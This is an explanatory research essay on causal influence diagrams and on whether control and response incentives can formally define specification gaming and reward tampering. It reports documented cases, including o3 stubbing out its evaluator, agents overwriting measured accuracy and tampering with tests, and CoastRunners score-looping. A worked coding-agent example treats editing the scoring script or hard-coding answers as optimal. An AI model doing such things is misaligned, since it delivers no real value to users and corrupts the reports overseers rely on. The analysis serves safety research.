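# Causal incentive criteria as definitions of specification gaming and reward tampering

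## What are the three failures, and what is a causal influence diagram?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It shows a decision, the variables the decision affects, and the quantity the decision-maker wants to maximize. Decision analysts have long used influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what an AI system would do, given the objective it optimizes. The graph shows which variables an optimal agent might have reason to control and which facts its decision might respond to.

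These incentives might also serve to define some AI failures. AI systems sometimes score well without doing what their designers wanted, and sometimes they interfere with the scoring itself. Researchers have mostly defined such failures in ordinary words and by example, which leaves room for argument about hard cases. A definition based on incentives would be more precise, but it would have to match the failures people already recognize.

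### Gaming, tampering and misgeneralization

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. In the best-known case, from 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a good score meant a good race. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

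The learning algorithm worked well here, but the score was a proxy, a measured quantity that earns reward in place of the intended outcome. The agent could score highly without winning the race. Krakovna and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. Their use of "specification" includes the training environment as well as the reward. The CoastRunners case supports this broad usage because, as Dharna and colleagues point out, the same scoring rule on a track without the lagoon would probably not have taught the agent to circle forever.

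Language models game specifications too. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly under the evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings to test for this. In one, a customer-service model can offer the link for rating its performance to friendly customers and withhold it from angry ones. Every model they tested gamed the specification at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings.

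Reward tampering occurs when an agent inappropriately influences the machinery that produces its reward, weakening the link between the reward it observes and the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this machinery the reward process. It typically includes the program that computes the reward, the data that program receives, and sometimes a way for users to update it. An agent can tamper by changing the reward function or by corrupting its inputs.

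METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a plain case. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave OpenAI's model o3 a task built around programming-contest problems. The model wrote code that replaced the evaluator with a stub that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program for each problem. The fault was that the agent could reach and rewrite the reward process; the evaluator's rule may have been perfectly good. o3 received no reward for its score on METR's tests, but METR takes the behaviour as evidence that the model had learned to cheat for reward during training, where the tasks were presumably similar.

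Tampering has since appeared in self-improving agents, which edit their own harness, the code that runs the underlying model, scores the results and decides which version to keep. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate the danger with a two-line edit, buried among harmless ones, that overwrites the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. They had an AI auditor read the published records of five such systems. It flagged at least one problem in 18 percent of iterations in the least affected system and 85 percent in the most affected. These rates depend on the auditor's judgement, because the real edits have no verified labels. They also include problems other than reward tampering, such as breaches of authorization and missing records of where a result came from.

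The terms in this area overlap. "Reward hacking" often means any cheating for a high score, which is how METR uses it. Krakovna and colleagues list reward tampering among the challenges of specification gaming, while Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that tampering excludes merely gaming a reward function. These usages are compatible if specification gaming means scoring well without achieving the intended outcome, and tampering that raises the score is the subset that works by interfering with the reward process. The boat's behavior was specification gaming but not tampering, because the boat didn't interfere with the scoring.

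Goal misgeneralization can happen when the objective is right and nobody has tampered with the reward process. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. During training, it shared the environment with an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following the new bot, even though it received negative reward at the wrong spheres and could observe that reward.

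The specification was sound, because the agent earned reward throughout training only for the correct order. The fault lies in what the agent learned. During training, following the partner also meant finding the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from cases where the system simply breaks, as when they flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map, doing nothing coherent. In goal misgeneralization, the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, in the sense that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. Its behaviour must also fail to fit the intended goal and fit some other goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour, so the definition does not require the network to contain a representation of the goal.

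### Causal models

All three descriptions depend on causal words such as "influence" and "interfere". Defining those words precisely requires a model that specifies what would have happened if something had been different.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explains the levels of causal question with a garden sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy in 90 percent of cases with the sprinkler on and in 10 percent with it off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. Laying fresh, healthy turf gives no information about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.5. Observing a variable's value is different from setting it, and only the direction of causation distinguishes the two.

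A counterfactual question is harder again. The grass is healthy today; would it have been healthy if the sprinkler had been on? To answer, one has to keep what today's grass reveals about this lawn and change only the sprinkler. Percentages like those above do not settle it. Perhaps nine lawns in ten need water and the tenth thrives only when dry. Or perhaps eight in ten need water, one is healthy whatever happens and one is never healthy. Both stories give the same result for every experiment with the sprinkler. Yet for a lawn that is healthy today, the probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler on is 0.9 in the first story and 1 in the second. (Carey gives a similar pair of models; with these shares the two agree exactly under every intervention.)

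A structural causal model has enough detail to answer such questions. Each endogenous variable, meaning one the model explains, has a function that determines its value from its direct causes and an exogenous variable. The exogenous variable represents whatever the model leaves out, such as the type of lawn. All the randomness in the model comes from a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, and their values determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

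An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. The potential response $Y_x$ is the value that another variable Y takes under this intervention.

Sometimes we want to know how much of an effect travels along one path. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use the example of a system that chooses posts D to show a user. The posts affect the number of clicks U both directly and through the user's opinion O. Let $O_d$ be the opinion the user would hold after seeing some other posts d. Then $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks when the user sees the usual posts but holds the opinion that d would have produced, so d affects the clicks only through opinion. This is a nested counterfactual, a potential response to a value that is itself a potential response.

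Nobody can put a user in that condition, since it combines the posts from one world with the opinion from another. Carey reports that critics object to such quantities because estimating them from data therefore requires assumptions that no experiment could test. The objection matters for anyone measuring an incentive in a deployed system, but it matters less in a worked example, where the modeller writes down every function and can calculate the answer.

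### Adding a decision and a utility

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a directed acyclic graph, so following its arrows never leads back to the starting node. Its nodes are squares for decisions, diamonds for the utility that the agent maximizes, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond stands for causal influence. An arrow into a square is an information link, meaning the agent knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from when it chooses. No arrows leave a utility node.

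The graph contains no numbers. An arrow from X to Y means that Y may depend directly on X, and a missing arrow means that it does not. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that a diagram alone can show that an instrumental goal (a means to reward that the agent has reason to pursue) is absent, but not that one is present. A graph is therefore said to *admit* an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, and only a particular model is said to *have* the incentive.

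A structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"), adds to the diagram a function for every node except the decision, and probabilities for the exogenous variables. The agent chooses the decision's function, called the policy, which selects a decision based on what the agent observes and possibly some private randomness. Plugging a policy into a SCIM turns it into an ordinary structural causal model, in which questions about interventions and counterfactuals have definite answers. An optimal policy is any policy that maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

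The utility node represents what the agent maximizes, which may differ from what the designer wants. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from an intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind.

### A coding agent and its scoring script

A small example can show both gaming and tampering. A coding agent receives a faulty program and a script that tests the program and returns a score. In its one decision, D, the agent can do nothing, fix the fault, hard-code the tests' expected answers, or edit the scoring script.

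The decision D affects the program S and the script M. S and M determine the reward R, which is the utility node. S alone determines W, the program's value to the user. W is an ordinary node because the agent receives no reward for it. The arrows are therefore D → S, D → M, S → R, M → R and S → W. An altered script returns 1 whatever the program does. An intact script returns 0.8 for a repaired program, 0.9 for a hard-coded one and 0 for an unchanged one.

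| Decision D | Program S | Script M | Reward R | Value to user W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | unchanged | intact | 0 | 0 |
| Fix the fault | repaired | intact | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hard-code the answers | hard-coded | intact | 0.9 | 0 |
| Edit the script | unchanged | altered | 1 | 0 |

No arrow enters D, so the agent observes nothing before it chooses, and a policy is either one of the four options or a lottery over them. The only optimal policy is to edit the script, which earns the full reward of 1 and leaves the user with a program as faulty as before. If the script were write-protected, the best option would be hard-coding, which earns 0.9, and W would still be 0. Fixing the fault is optimal only when both shortcuts are unavailable.

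Real tests can score an honest repair lower than a fake one. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) call every test suite a proxy for what people want, and they found tests that required a typo in the output. A correct program would fail such a test, while a program that copies the expected answers would pass. One of the settings used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also includes an incorrect test case, so a model that passes all the tests has gamed them.

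Coding agents also try the options in the table. The Qwen Team reports that an automated review of Qwen-Turbo's behaviour during training found overfitting to visible tests in 30 percent of runs, tampering with the evaluation harness in 8 percent and tampering with the tests' expected results in 4 percent. These moves did not succeed as they do in the example. The model passed the final check in 60 percent of runs overall, but in only 41 percent of the runs in which it tampered with the harness. These figures do not isolate the effect of tampering, because the team had already closed off some of the easier shortcuts and agents may tamper mainly on tasks they are failing anyway. But they do mean that "editing is optimal" is an assumption about a badly protected script, not a general fact about coding agents.

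The example also gives a simple nested counterfactual. Suppose the agent edits the script, so that R = 1. If we change only the script, to what it would have been had the agent done nothing, R falls to 0, because the script is intact and the program is still faulty. If we instead change only the program, to what it would have been had the agent fixed it, R stays at 1, because the edited script ignores the program.

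### What a definition has to get right

A formal definition of these failures has to cover the clear cases, counting the circling boat and the hard-coded answers as specification gaming, and o3's replaced evaluator and the edited script as reward tampering. It also has to exclude honest work, which is difficult. The agent that fixes the fault raises its reward from 0 to 0.8 by changing the program. The agent that hard-codes the answers also raises its reward by changing the program, along the same arrows from D to S to R. The two cases differ in W, which plays no part in the agent's utility.

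Finally, a definition has to distinguish the failures because they need different remedies. Gaming that leaves the reward process alone calls for a better objective, while tampering calls for a better-protected reward process. Neither remedy would have helped the agent that followed the anti-expert, which kept collecting negative reward even though its objective was correct and its reward process was intact. An agent that maximized the utility in its diagram would not have done this.

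## How are control and response incentives defined?

Decision analysts measure the value of control by asking how much better a decision-maker could do if it could also set some other variable directly. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used this idea to define what an agent would like to influence. An agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable X if

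$$\max_{\pi,\,g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}] \;>\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U].$$

The right-hand side is the highest expected utility the agent can reach by choosing its policy π. On the left-hand side, the agent also chooses $g^X$, a new rule for how X depends on its direct causes. Changing the rule is called a soft intervention, whereas do(X = x) fixes X at a single value.

One example is a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve someone's fitness. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from that count. Control over the person's physical activity would be useful because activity affects fitness. Control over the tracker's firmware would also be useful, but because a more accurate count allows a better recommendation. Improving the distance estimate would be useless because the estimate adds no information to the step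 count. The graphical test follows the same reasoning by first removing the arrows into the decision from useless observations. The graph then admits an intervention incentive on X exactly when a directed path still leads from X to a utility node.

### The opponent who will not resign

This test ignores whether the agent can affect X. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that by this definition a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though it may have no way to do so. They conclude that the 2019 definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

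Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that we may wish gravity were weaker but can't do much about it. They defend value of control on the grounds that a diagram only approximates reality. Someone had shown that the right sequence of inputs makes the game Super Mario run arbitrary code, and an agent might find a similar route to its reward that the designer's diagram leaves out. That's a good reason to use value of control when deciding what to protect, but not when predicting what an agent will do with the powers it has, and a definition of gaming or tampering requires that kind of prediction.

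The gap matters in one of the paper's own applications. A question-answering system that earns reward for correct answers may have reason to make self-fulfilling predictions, since a respected forecast of bankruptcy can cause the bankruptcy. A proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, tosses a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system earns reward for accuracy. After tails, the system would still gain from controlling the world, so the intervention incentive remains. But an unread answer can't change anything, so there would be no incentive under a definition based on behaviour.

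### Control by way of the decision

Carey and colleagues therefore required that an agent be able to influence a variable as well as benefit from doing so. In their example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive on illness because the choice doesn't affect it.

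Everitt, Carey and colleagues renamed this the instrumental control incentive, or ICI. A model has an ICI on X in a decision context $pa^D$, meaning a set of values that the agent observes before choosing, if for every optimal policy π*

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D].$$

The right-hand side is the optimal policy's expected utility. On the left, X takes the value $X_d$ that it would have had under another decision d, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its effects that don't pass through X. If this substitution changes expected utility, the decision's influence on X matters to the agent.

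The 2021 definition and the extended treatment in Carey's thesis do not specify whether the inequality must hold for some d or for every d. The 2020 version requires it only for some alternative d, which is the sensible reading. When d is the decision the agent actually takes, $X_d$ is X and the two sides are equal, so requiring the inequality for every d would rule out any agent that chooses without randomizing.

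In the fourth post of their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea more simply. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. X has an ICI if the choice of the first copy affects utility.

The difference between the two sides of the formula is the effect of the decision on utility by way of X. Judea Pearl called this a natural indirect effect. It comes from mediation analysis, which studies how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) exists when this effect is nonzero under every optimal policy.

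The formula contains "≠" where one might expect "<". Suppose a coding agent can only do nothing or fix the fault, and the reward is 0.8 for a fix minus 0.1 for the processor time it uses. Fixing is optimal and earns 0.7. If the processor time alone were what it would have been had the agent done nothing, the reward would rise to 0.8. Processor time therefore has an ICI, although the agent uses it only because the fix requires it and would gladly do without. The word "control" suggests a purpose that the formula doesn't require. (Intention is a separate concept, with a formula of its own in Carey's thesis.)

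### The incentives of the coding agent

In the coding example, the only optimal policy is to edit the scoring script M, which earns a reward R of 1. Replacing only M with the version that would exist if the agent had done nothing would lower R to 0, as shown in the previous section. M therefore has an ICI.

The program S has no such incentive, because the altered script does not use the program, so no choice of d makes a difference. The user's benefit W has none because the reward doesn't depend on it. The reward R trivially has one, because replacing it with the reward for doing nothing changes it from 1 to 0. Any utility node that some other decision would have changed has one for the same reason.

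If the script is write-protected, an attempted edit earns 0 and hard-coding is the best option, with a reward of 0.9. The table compares the two models. The arrows show how the reward changes when the variable takes the value it would have had if the agent had done nothing. Value of control is the gain from setting the variable directly, assuming the highest possible reward is 1.

| Variable | ICI, editable script | Value of control, editable script | ICI, protected script | Value of control, protected script |
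|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program S | no (1 → 1) | 0 | yes (0.9 → 0) | 0 |
| Script M | yes (1 → 0) | 0 | no (0.9 → 0.9) | 0.1 |
| Reward R | yes (1 → 0) | 0 | yes (0.9 → 0) | 0.1 |
| User's benefit W | no (1 → 1) | 0 | no (0.9 → 0.9) | 0 |

The script has no value of control in the model where the agent edits it, because the agent can already change the script as it likes and direct control would add nothing. If the script is protected, it does have value of control, because the agent would now gain from a power it lacks. Value of control is therefore both too broad and too narrow as a guide to behaviour, since it includes the resignation that the chess program can't cause and misses the edit that the coding agent makes.

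An ICI is also a poor guide to how much the agent gains by choosing one option over another. Editing earns 0.2 more than fixing. But if the agent chose editing and the script alone were changed to its intact state under fixing, the program would still be faulty and the agent would lose the full reward of 1. If only the program were changed to its repaired state under fixing, the agent would lose nothing. These two indirect effects don't add up to the total effect, because repairing the program adds reward only when the script is intact.

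Carey extends the definition from single variables to sets of variables, and a small change to the example shows why this is useful. Suppose there are two copies of the script, editing alters both, and either altered copy is enough to produce a reward of 1. Restoring only one copy leaves the reward at 1, so neither copy has an ICI alone. Restoring both lowers the reward to 0, so the pair has an ICI, which a check of one file at a time would miss.

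### What the graph can settle

These calculations required every function in the model, but often only the arrows are known. For that case, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a graph with a single decision admits an ICI on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision D through X to a utility node U. This path is written D → X → U, where each arrow may stand for a chain of several. The path may end at X, so X can itself be a utility node.

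The criterion is sound, meaning that it never rules out an incentive that some model with that graph has. Suppose the graph has no directed path from D through X to a utility node. Then either no directed path leads from D to X, or none leads from X to a utility node. In the first case, changing the decision does not change X, so $X_d = X$. In the second, changing X does not change utility. In both cases, $U_{X_d} = U$ for every value of the exogenous variables, so the expectations are equal.

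The criterion is also complete, meaning that it rules out an incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. The proof constructs a model with an ICI for any graph with such a path. The decision is 0 or 1. Every variable on the path copies the one before it, regardless of its other causes, and all variables off the path are 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, every later variable on the path becomes 0, including the utility.

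If the graph has no such path, no model with that graph has the incentive. A path only guarantees that at least one model has it, and that model may be as contrived as the copying model just described. For example, the graph contains D → S → R, so it admits an ICI on the program S. The model with the protected script has this incentive, but the model with the editable script doesn't, even though both have the same graph. Carey leaves open how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. He suggests that a result like the one for statistical dependence might hold, where variables are dependent in almost all models if the graph allows them to be.

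Researchers still use the path criterion, and it is easy to confuse a diagram that admits an incentive with an agent that has one. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method against multi-step reward hacking, includes a theorem about which later states and rewards an agent "has" a control incentive on. Its proof applies the path criterion, which shows only that the diagram admits those incentives. The theorem's other half, which lists variables without an incentive, needs no such qualification.

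Designers can also use the criterion to rule out incentives. In the recommendation example, a path runs from posts through the user's opinions to clicks, so the graph admits an ICI on opinions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the utility, so the graph no longer admits the ICI. The system can still cause harm as a side effect, and Carey defines impact incentives to cover this.

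### Response incentives

An ICI concerns what follows from the decision. Response incentives concern what the decision depends on. According to Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a policy responds to X if there is some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the exogenous variables for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to some intervention on X. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the agent can't notice that someone has interfered with X and adopt a new policy.

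Nothing has a response incentive in the coding example, because the agent observes nothing. If the agent first reads the script's file permission P, which is "protected" half the time, its best policy is to edit when the file is open and hard-code when it is protected, for an average reward of 0.95. An agent that couldn't see P would do best to hard-code every time, earning 0.9. Every optimal policy therefore responds to P, so P has a response incentive. If an administrator sets the permission, the administrator's choice has one too, although the agent never observes that choice directly. The ICI formula refers to a decision context because an ICI can depend on what the agent observes. Here, the script has an ICI only when the agent sees an open file, and the program has one only when the agent sees a protected file.

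An agent has a response incentive on a variable only if it can get information about the variable and that information is useful for its decision. In Carey and colleagues' lecturer example, only the number of graduate students in the class meets both conditions. Student illness would be useful to know about, but the lecturer can't know it in advance. The lecturer does know the reviews of a recent paper, but they are irrelevant to the lecture.

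To read this off a graph, we need to find the observations that could be useful given everything else the agent knows. We can do this with d-separation, which tests whether information can flow along a path between two variables when some set Z of variables is known. The path may follow arrows in either direction. Knowing the middle variable blocks the flow in a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C. A collider A → B ← C blocks the flow unless B, or something downstream of B, is known. (If a fire has two independent possible causes, learning about one gives you no information about the other until you know there was a fire.) If Z blocks every path, the two variables are d-separated, and they are independent given Z in every model with that graph.

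An observation X is nonrequisite if it is d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations:

$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here $Pa^D$ is the set of observations and $U^D$ is the set of those utility nodes. All other observations are requisite. Deleting the arrows from nonrequisite observations to the decision gives the minimal reduction of the graph. A graph with a single decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D.

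Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply it to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this invented population, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the applicant's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The utility is the prediction's accuracy, which depends on the predicted and the actual grade.

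Gender affects accuracy through the prediction, but the prediction is the decision, which is known, so this path is blocked. A second path runs from gender to the prediction, back up to the high school, and then through education and grade to accuracy. The prediction is a collider on this path, so knowing it opens the path at that point, but the high school is also known and blocks it. Gender is therefore nonrequisite, and its arrow to the prediction is removed. The high school can still inform the prediction through education and grade, so its arrow stays. This preserves the path from race to high school to prediction, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

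The proof of soundness depends on the lemma that some optimal policy uses only the requisite observations. If X has no path to the decision in the minimal reduction, then changing X never changes what this policy does, so not every optimal policy responds to X.

Proving completeness again requires building a model. In the simplest case, a hidden coin S is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent observes X = W·S, and utility is S·D. W is normally 1, so the agent sees the coin, matches it and gets a utility of 1. If W is set to 0, the observation is always 0, so the decision can no longer follow the coin and expected utility is 0 under any policy. The agent's decision must therefore change for at least one result of the coin, so W has a response incentive.

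### A definition that matches a failure

Fairness research supplies a case in which an incentive corresponds exactly to a failure that others had already defined. Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A, such as race, if

$$\Pr_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid pa^D, a) = \Pr_\pi(D = d \mid pa^D, a)$$

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every context $pa^D$ that can occur with a. In words: take a person with attribute a and everything the system saw about them, and ask how the system would have decided had the attribute been a′. The chances of each decision must be the same.

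Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a response incentive on A is present exactly when no optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to A. Fairness compares the probabilities of decisions, while a response incentive compares the decision itself in each setting of the exogenous variables, so a policy that randomizes could be fair and still decide differently for the same person when A changes. If some optimal policy is fair, however, it can be replaced with a deterministic policy that, in each context, takes the first decision in some fixed order among those the original might have chosen. The new policy is still optimal, and changing A never changes its decision, so there is no response incentive on A. Conversely, an optimal policy that never responds to A makes the same decision with and without the change, so its decision probabilities are also the same and it is fair.

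The result is stronger than an earlier one by Kusner and colleagues, which showed that a decision can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is causally upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream of the predicted grade, so the prediction can be unfair with respect to either, but accuracy can require unfairness only with respect to race. Value of information, the gain from observing a variable before deciding, can't be used to identify this incentive. The graph admits a response incentive on race even though race has no value of information once the school is known.

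Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest withholding the high school from the predictor. This removes the response incentive on race, but it also removes the only useful input, so the predictor can do no better than predict the same grade for every applicant. Designers can use the diagram to find the objectionable path, but they still have to judge whether removing it is worth the lost accuracy.

The theorem works because counterfactual unfairness is defined without mentioning incentives, so it is possible to prove that the incentive matches it. The designer also specifies in advance which attribute is sensitive. A comparable definition of specification gaming or reward tampering would need a description of the failure that doesn't mention incentives, and a way to mark which influences are illegitimate.

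The value of this match depends on how well counterfactual fairness captures fairness, though. Carey cites the Berkeley admissions case, where the university rejected women more often because they tended to apply to more competitive departments. Gender affected admission through department choice, which counts as counterfactual unfairness. Silvia Chiappa, a researcher on causal fairness, argues that it was not unfair on the college's part. This dispute does not affect the theorem, which concerns only what the optimal policies do.

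It also doesn't show how any particular trained system behaves. A predictor may use gender even when doing so doesn't help it, since some optimal policies can respond to a useless observation and a badly trained policy can respond to anything. Carey and colleagues regard the focus on incentives as an advantage because it lets one judge a training method before examining the models it produces.

### One decision at a time

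All these definitions assume a single decision. They can also cover several steps if one treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that one can then no longer say which step an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to fix every decision except one and study that one, but the incentives found then depend on how the others are fixed.

Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens when two dials both show 9. The position of the second dial has an ICI if the agent has set the first to 9, but not if it has set the first to 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the agent does with the second. One can therefore ask whether an incentive is present under all optimal policies, some optimal policy, all policies or some policy. In the lock example, it is present in every version except "all policies". The path criteria can still rule out all four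 versions, because none exists if the single-decision test finds no path when the other decisions are treated as ordinary variables.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as the agent and its utility. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a method in which a system estimates the expected reward of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. In one diagram, the system maximizes the reward, which depends on the next state of the environment, so the next state lies on a path from decision to utility. In another, the system maximizes its estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state is not on such a path. The ICI then disappears, although the machine is the same and its influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to its objective.

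Everitt, Fox and colleagues find the same difficulty in actor-critic systems, where a critic learns to predict reward and scores an actor's actions. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, but under the single-decision criterion it has no incentive to do so. They advise using that criterion only when nothing else in the system would adapt to the imagined change. A learning critic does adapt, so much of reinforcement learning doesn't meet this condition.

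### Strength, structure and other worlds

Under these definitions, an incentive is either present or absent, regardless of its size. Suppose the altered script returned 1 for a faulty program and 0.999 for a repaired one. The program would then have an ICI, as the script does, although its effect on the reward would be only a thousandth as large. Carey considers this a real obstacle for safety work, because much of what we care about depends on how strongly one variable responds to another. He recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for uses.

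The definitions also depend on the right causal graph, which behaviour alone may not reveal. Carey gives a pair of models in which a variable W copies the decision D, which is 0 or 1. Utility is W + D in the first model and 2D in the second, where W has no effect on it. The two models produce identical data whatever policy the agent follows. In both, the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 2. But if W took the value it would have had under decision 0 while D stayed at 1, utility would fall to 1 in the first model and stay at 2 in the second, so only the first has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on W. An experimenter could tell the two models apart by setting W directly. Designers of AI systems may not need to experiment, because the causal relations often follow from how they built the agent and its objective, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out. However, a fixed graph is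 a poor description when the causal relations change.

The last difficulty is that response incentives, like the nested counterfactuals discussed earlier, cannot be tested directly by experiment. Nested counterfactuals combine two worlds, and response incentives compare the decisions made in two versions of the same situation. Carey thinks this matters little when the graph is enough to determine whether an incentive exists, but more when someone wants to measure how strong it is.

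Because of this difficulty, experiments sometimes cannot show whether an incentive is present. Suppose an agent chooses one of two generators, which sends a random bit to a server and a copy of it to the user. Utility is 1 if the copy matches the server's bit and 0 otherwise. The copy always matches, so every policy is optimal. The two generators might always produce the same bit as each other, or always opposite bits. No experiment can distinguish these cases, because each generator produces 0 and 1 equally often and nobody sees what the unchosen one would have sent. But whether there is an ICI on the copy depends on what happens to utility when only the copy is changed to what it would have been with the other generator. If the generators produce the same bit, the copy still matches and there is no ICI. If they produce opposite bits, the copy never matches, so utility falls to 0 and there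 is an ICI.

No data would support assuming that the two bits are independent, and so match half the time, over any other assumption. The agent is unlikely to know either. Carey cites a theorem by Richens and Everitt that agents which perform well across many changes to their environment must have learned its causal structure. That knowledge concerns the results of interventions, and he sees less reason to expect that an agent could answer questions about situations that can't occur. He suggests looking for definitions of these incentives that are easier to test.

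## Can an incentive on a proxy or reward node define specification gaming?

An agent that games its specification raises its reward without producing the intended outcome. One might therefore define gaming as an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the reward, or on the proxy that determines it. Two variants of the coding example test this definition. In both, the scoring script is write-protected, so trying to edit it earns nothing. They differ only in how many points a program with hard-coded answers scores on the tests.

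| Decision D | Reward R, weak tests | Reward R, strong tests | Value to user W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fix the fault | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Hard-code the answers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Try to edit the script | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the tests are weak, the optimal policy is to hard-code the answers, which does not benefit the user. When the tests are strong, the optimal policy is to fix the fault. A definition of specification gaming should apply to the weak-tests variant but not the strong-tests one.

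### An incentive to control the reward

The weak-tests variant is the protected-script model from the previous section, where the agent has ICIs on the program S and the reward R but not on the script M or the user's benefit W. The agent has the same ICIs with strong tests. If S or R alone took the value it would have had if the agent had done nothing, the reward would fall from 0.8 to 0, while changing M or W in this way would still make no difference to the reward. So the honest agent and the gaming agent have the same control incentives.

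The result for R doesn't depend on these numbers. When R is the only utility node, replacing it with its value under another decision gives the reward for that decision. An optimal policy earns the highest expected reward, so R has an ICI if any decision earns less. It has none only if all decisions earn the same, which would make the reward useless for training.

Designers want this kind of incentive. When Everitt, Carey and colleagues redesign their content recommender, they remove the ICI on the user's opinions but keep the one on predicted clicks, because it gives the system a reason to deliver content that users like. Likewise, the theorem in *MONA* about control incentives on all later rewards applies whether or not the agent earns those rewards honestly. *MONA* defines reward hacking separately, as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it.

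### A path around the intended outcome

Perhaps the problem is how the agent's influence reaches the reward. In the coding example, the path D → S → R doesn't pass through W, so the agent can raise its reward without helping the user. One could define gaming as the presence of such a path.

Some accounts of reward hacking in language models come close to this. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences to score responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides a response's features into causal factors, which matter to the true reward, and spurious ones, such as length or style. Both have arrows into the predicted reward. The paper attributes reward hacking to the arrow from the spurious factors and proposes a reward model that ignores those factors.

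Removing that arrow is a sensible design goal, since it closes a route to undeserved reward. But the arrow's presence shows only that gaming is possible. If a reward model gives a tiny bonus for length and a large one for correctness, the best response is a correct answer with some padding. In the coding example, the bypass exists even when the tests are strong, but the optimal agent doesn't use it to cheat.

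Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study the same problem for people who adapt to a scoring rule, such as applicants who learn how a company screens them. They say a rule incentivizes improvement if people's adaptation raises the true outcome on average, and gaming otherwise. They warn against judging a rule by whether it relies on features that don't cause the outcome.

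In their example, X causes a person's skill Y, and Z is only a sign of skill. The score is Z. A person can change X by a and Z by b, at a cost of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{11}a^2 + 2C_{12}ab + C_{22}b^2\right),$$

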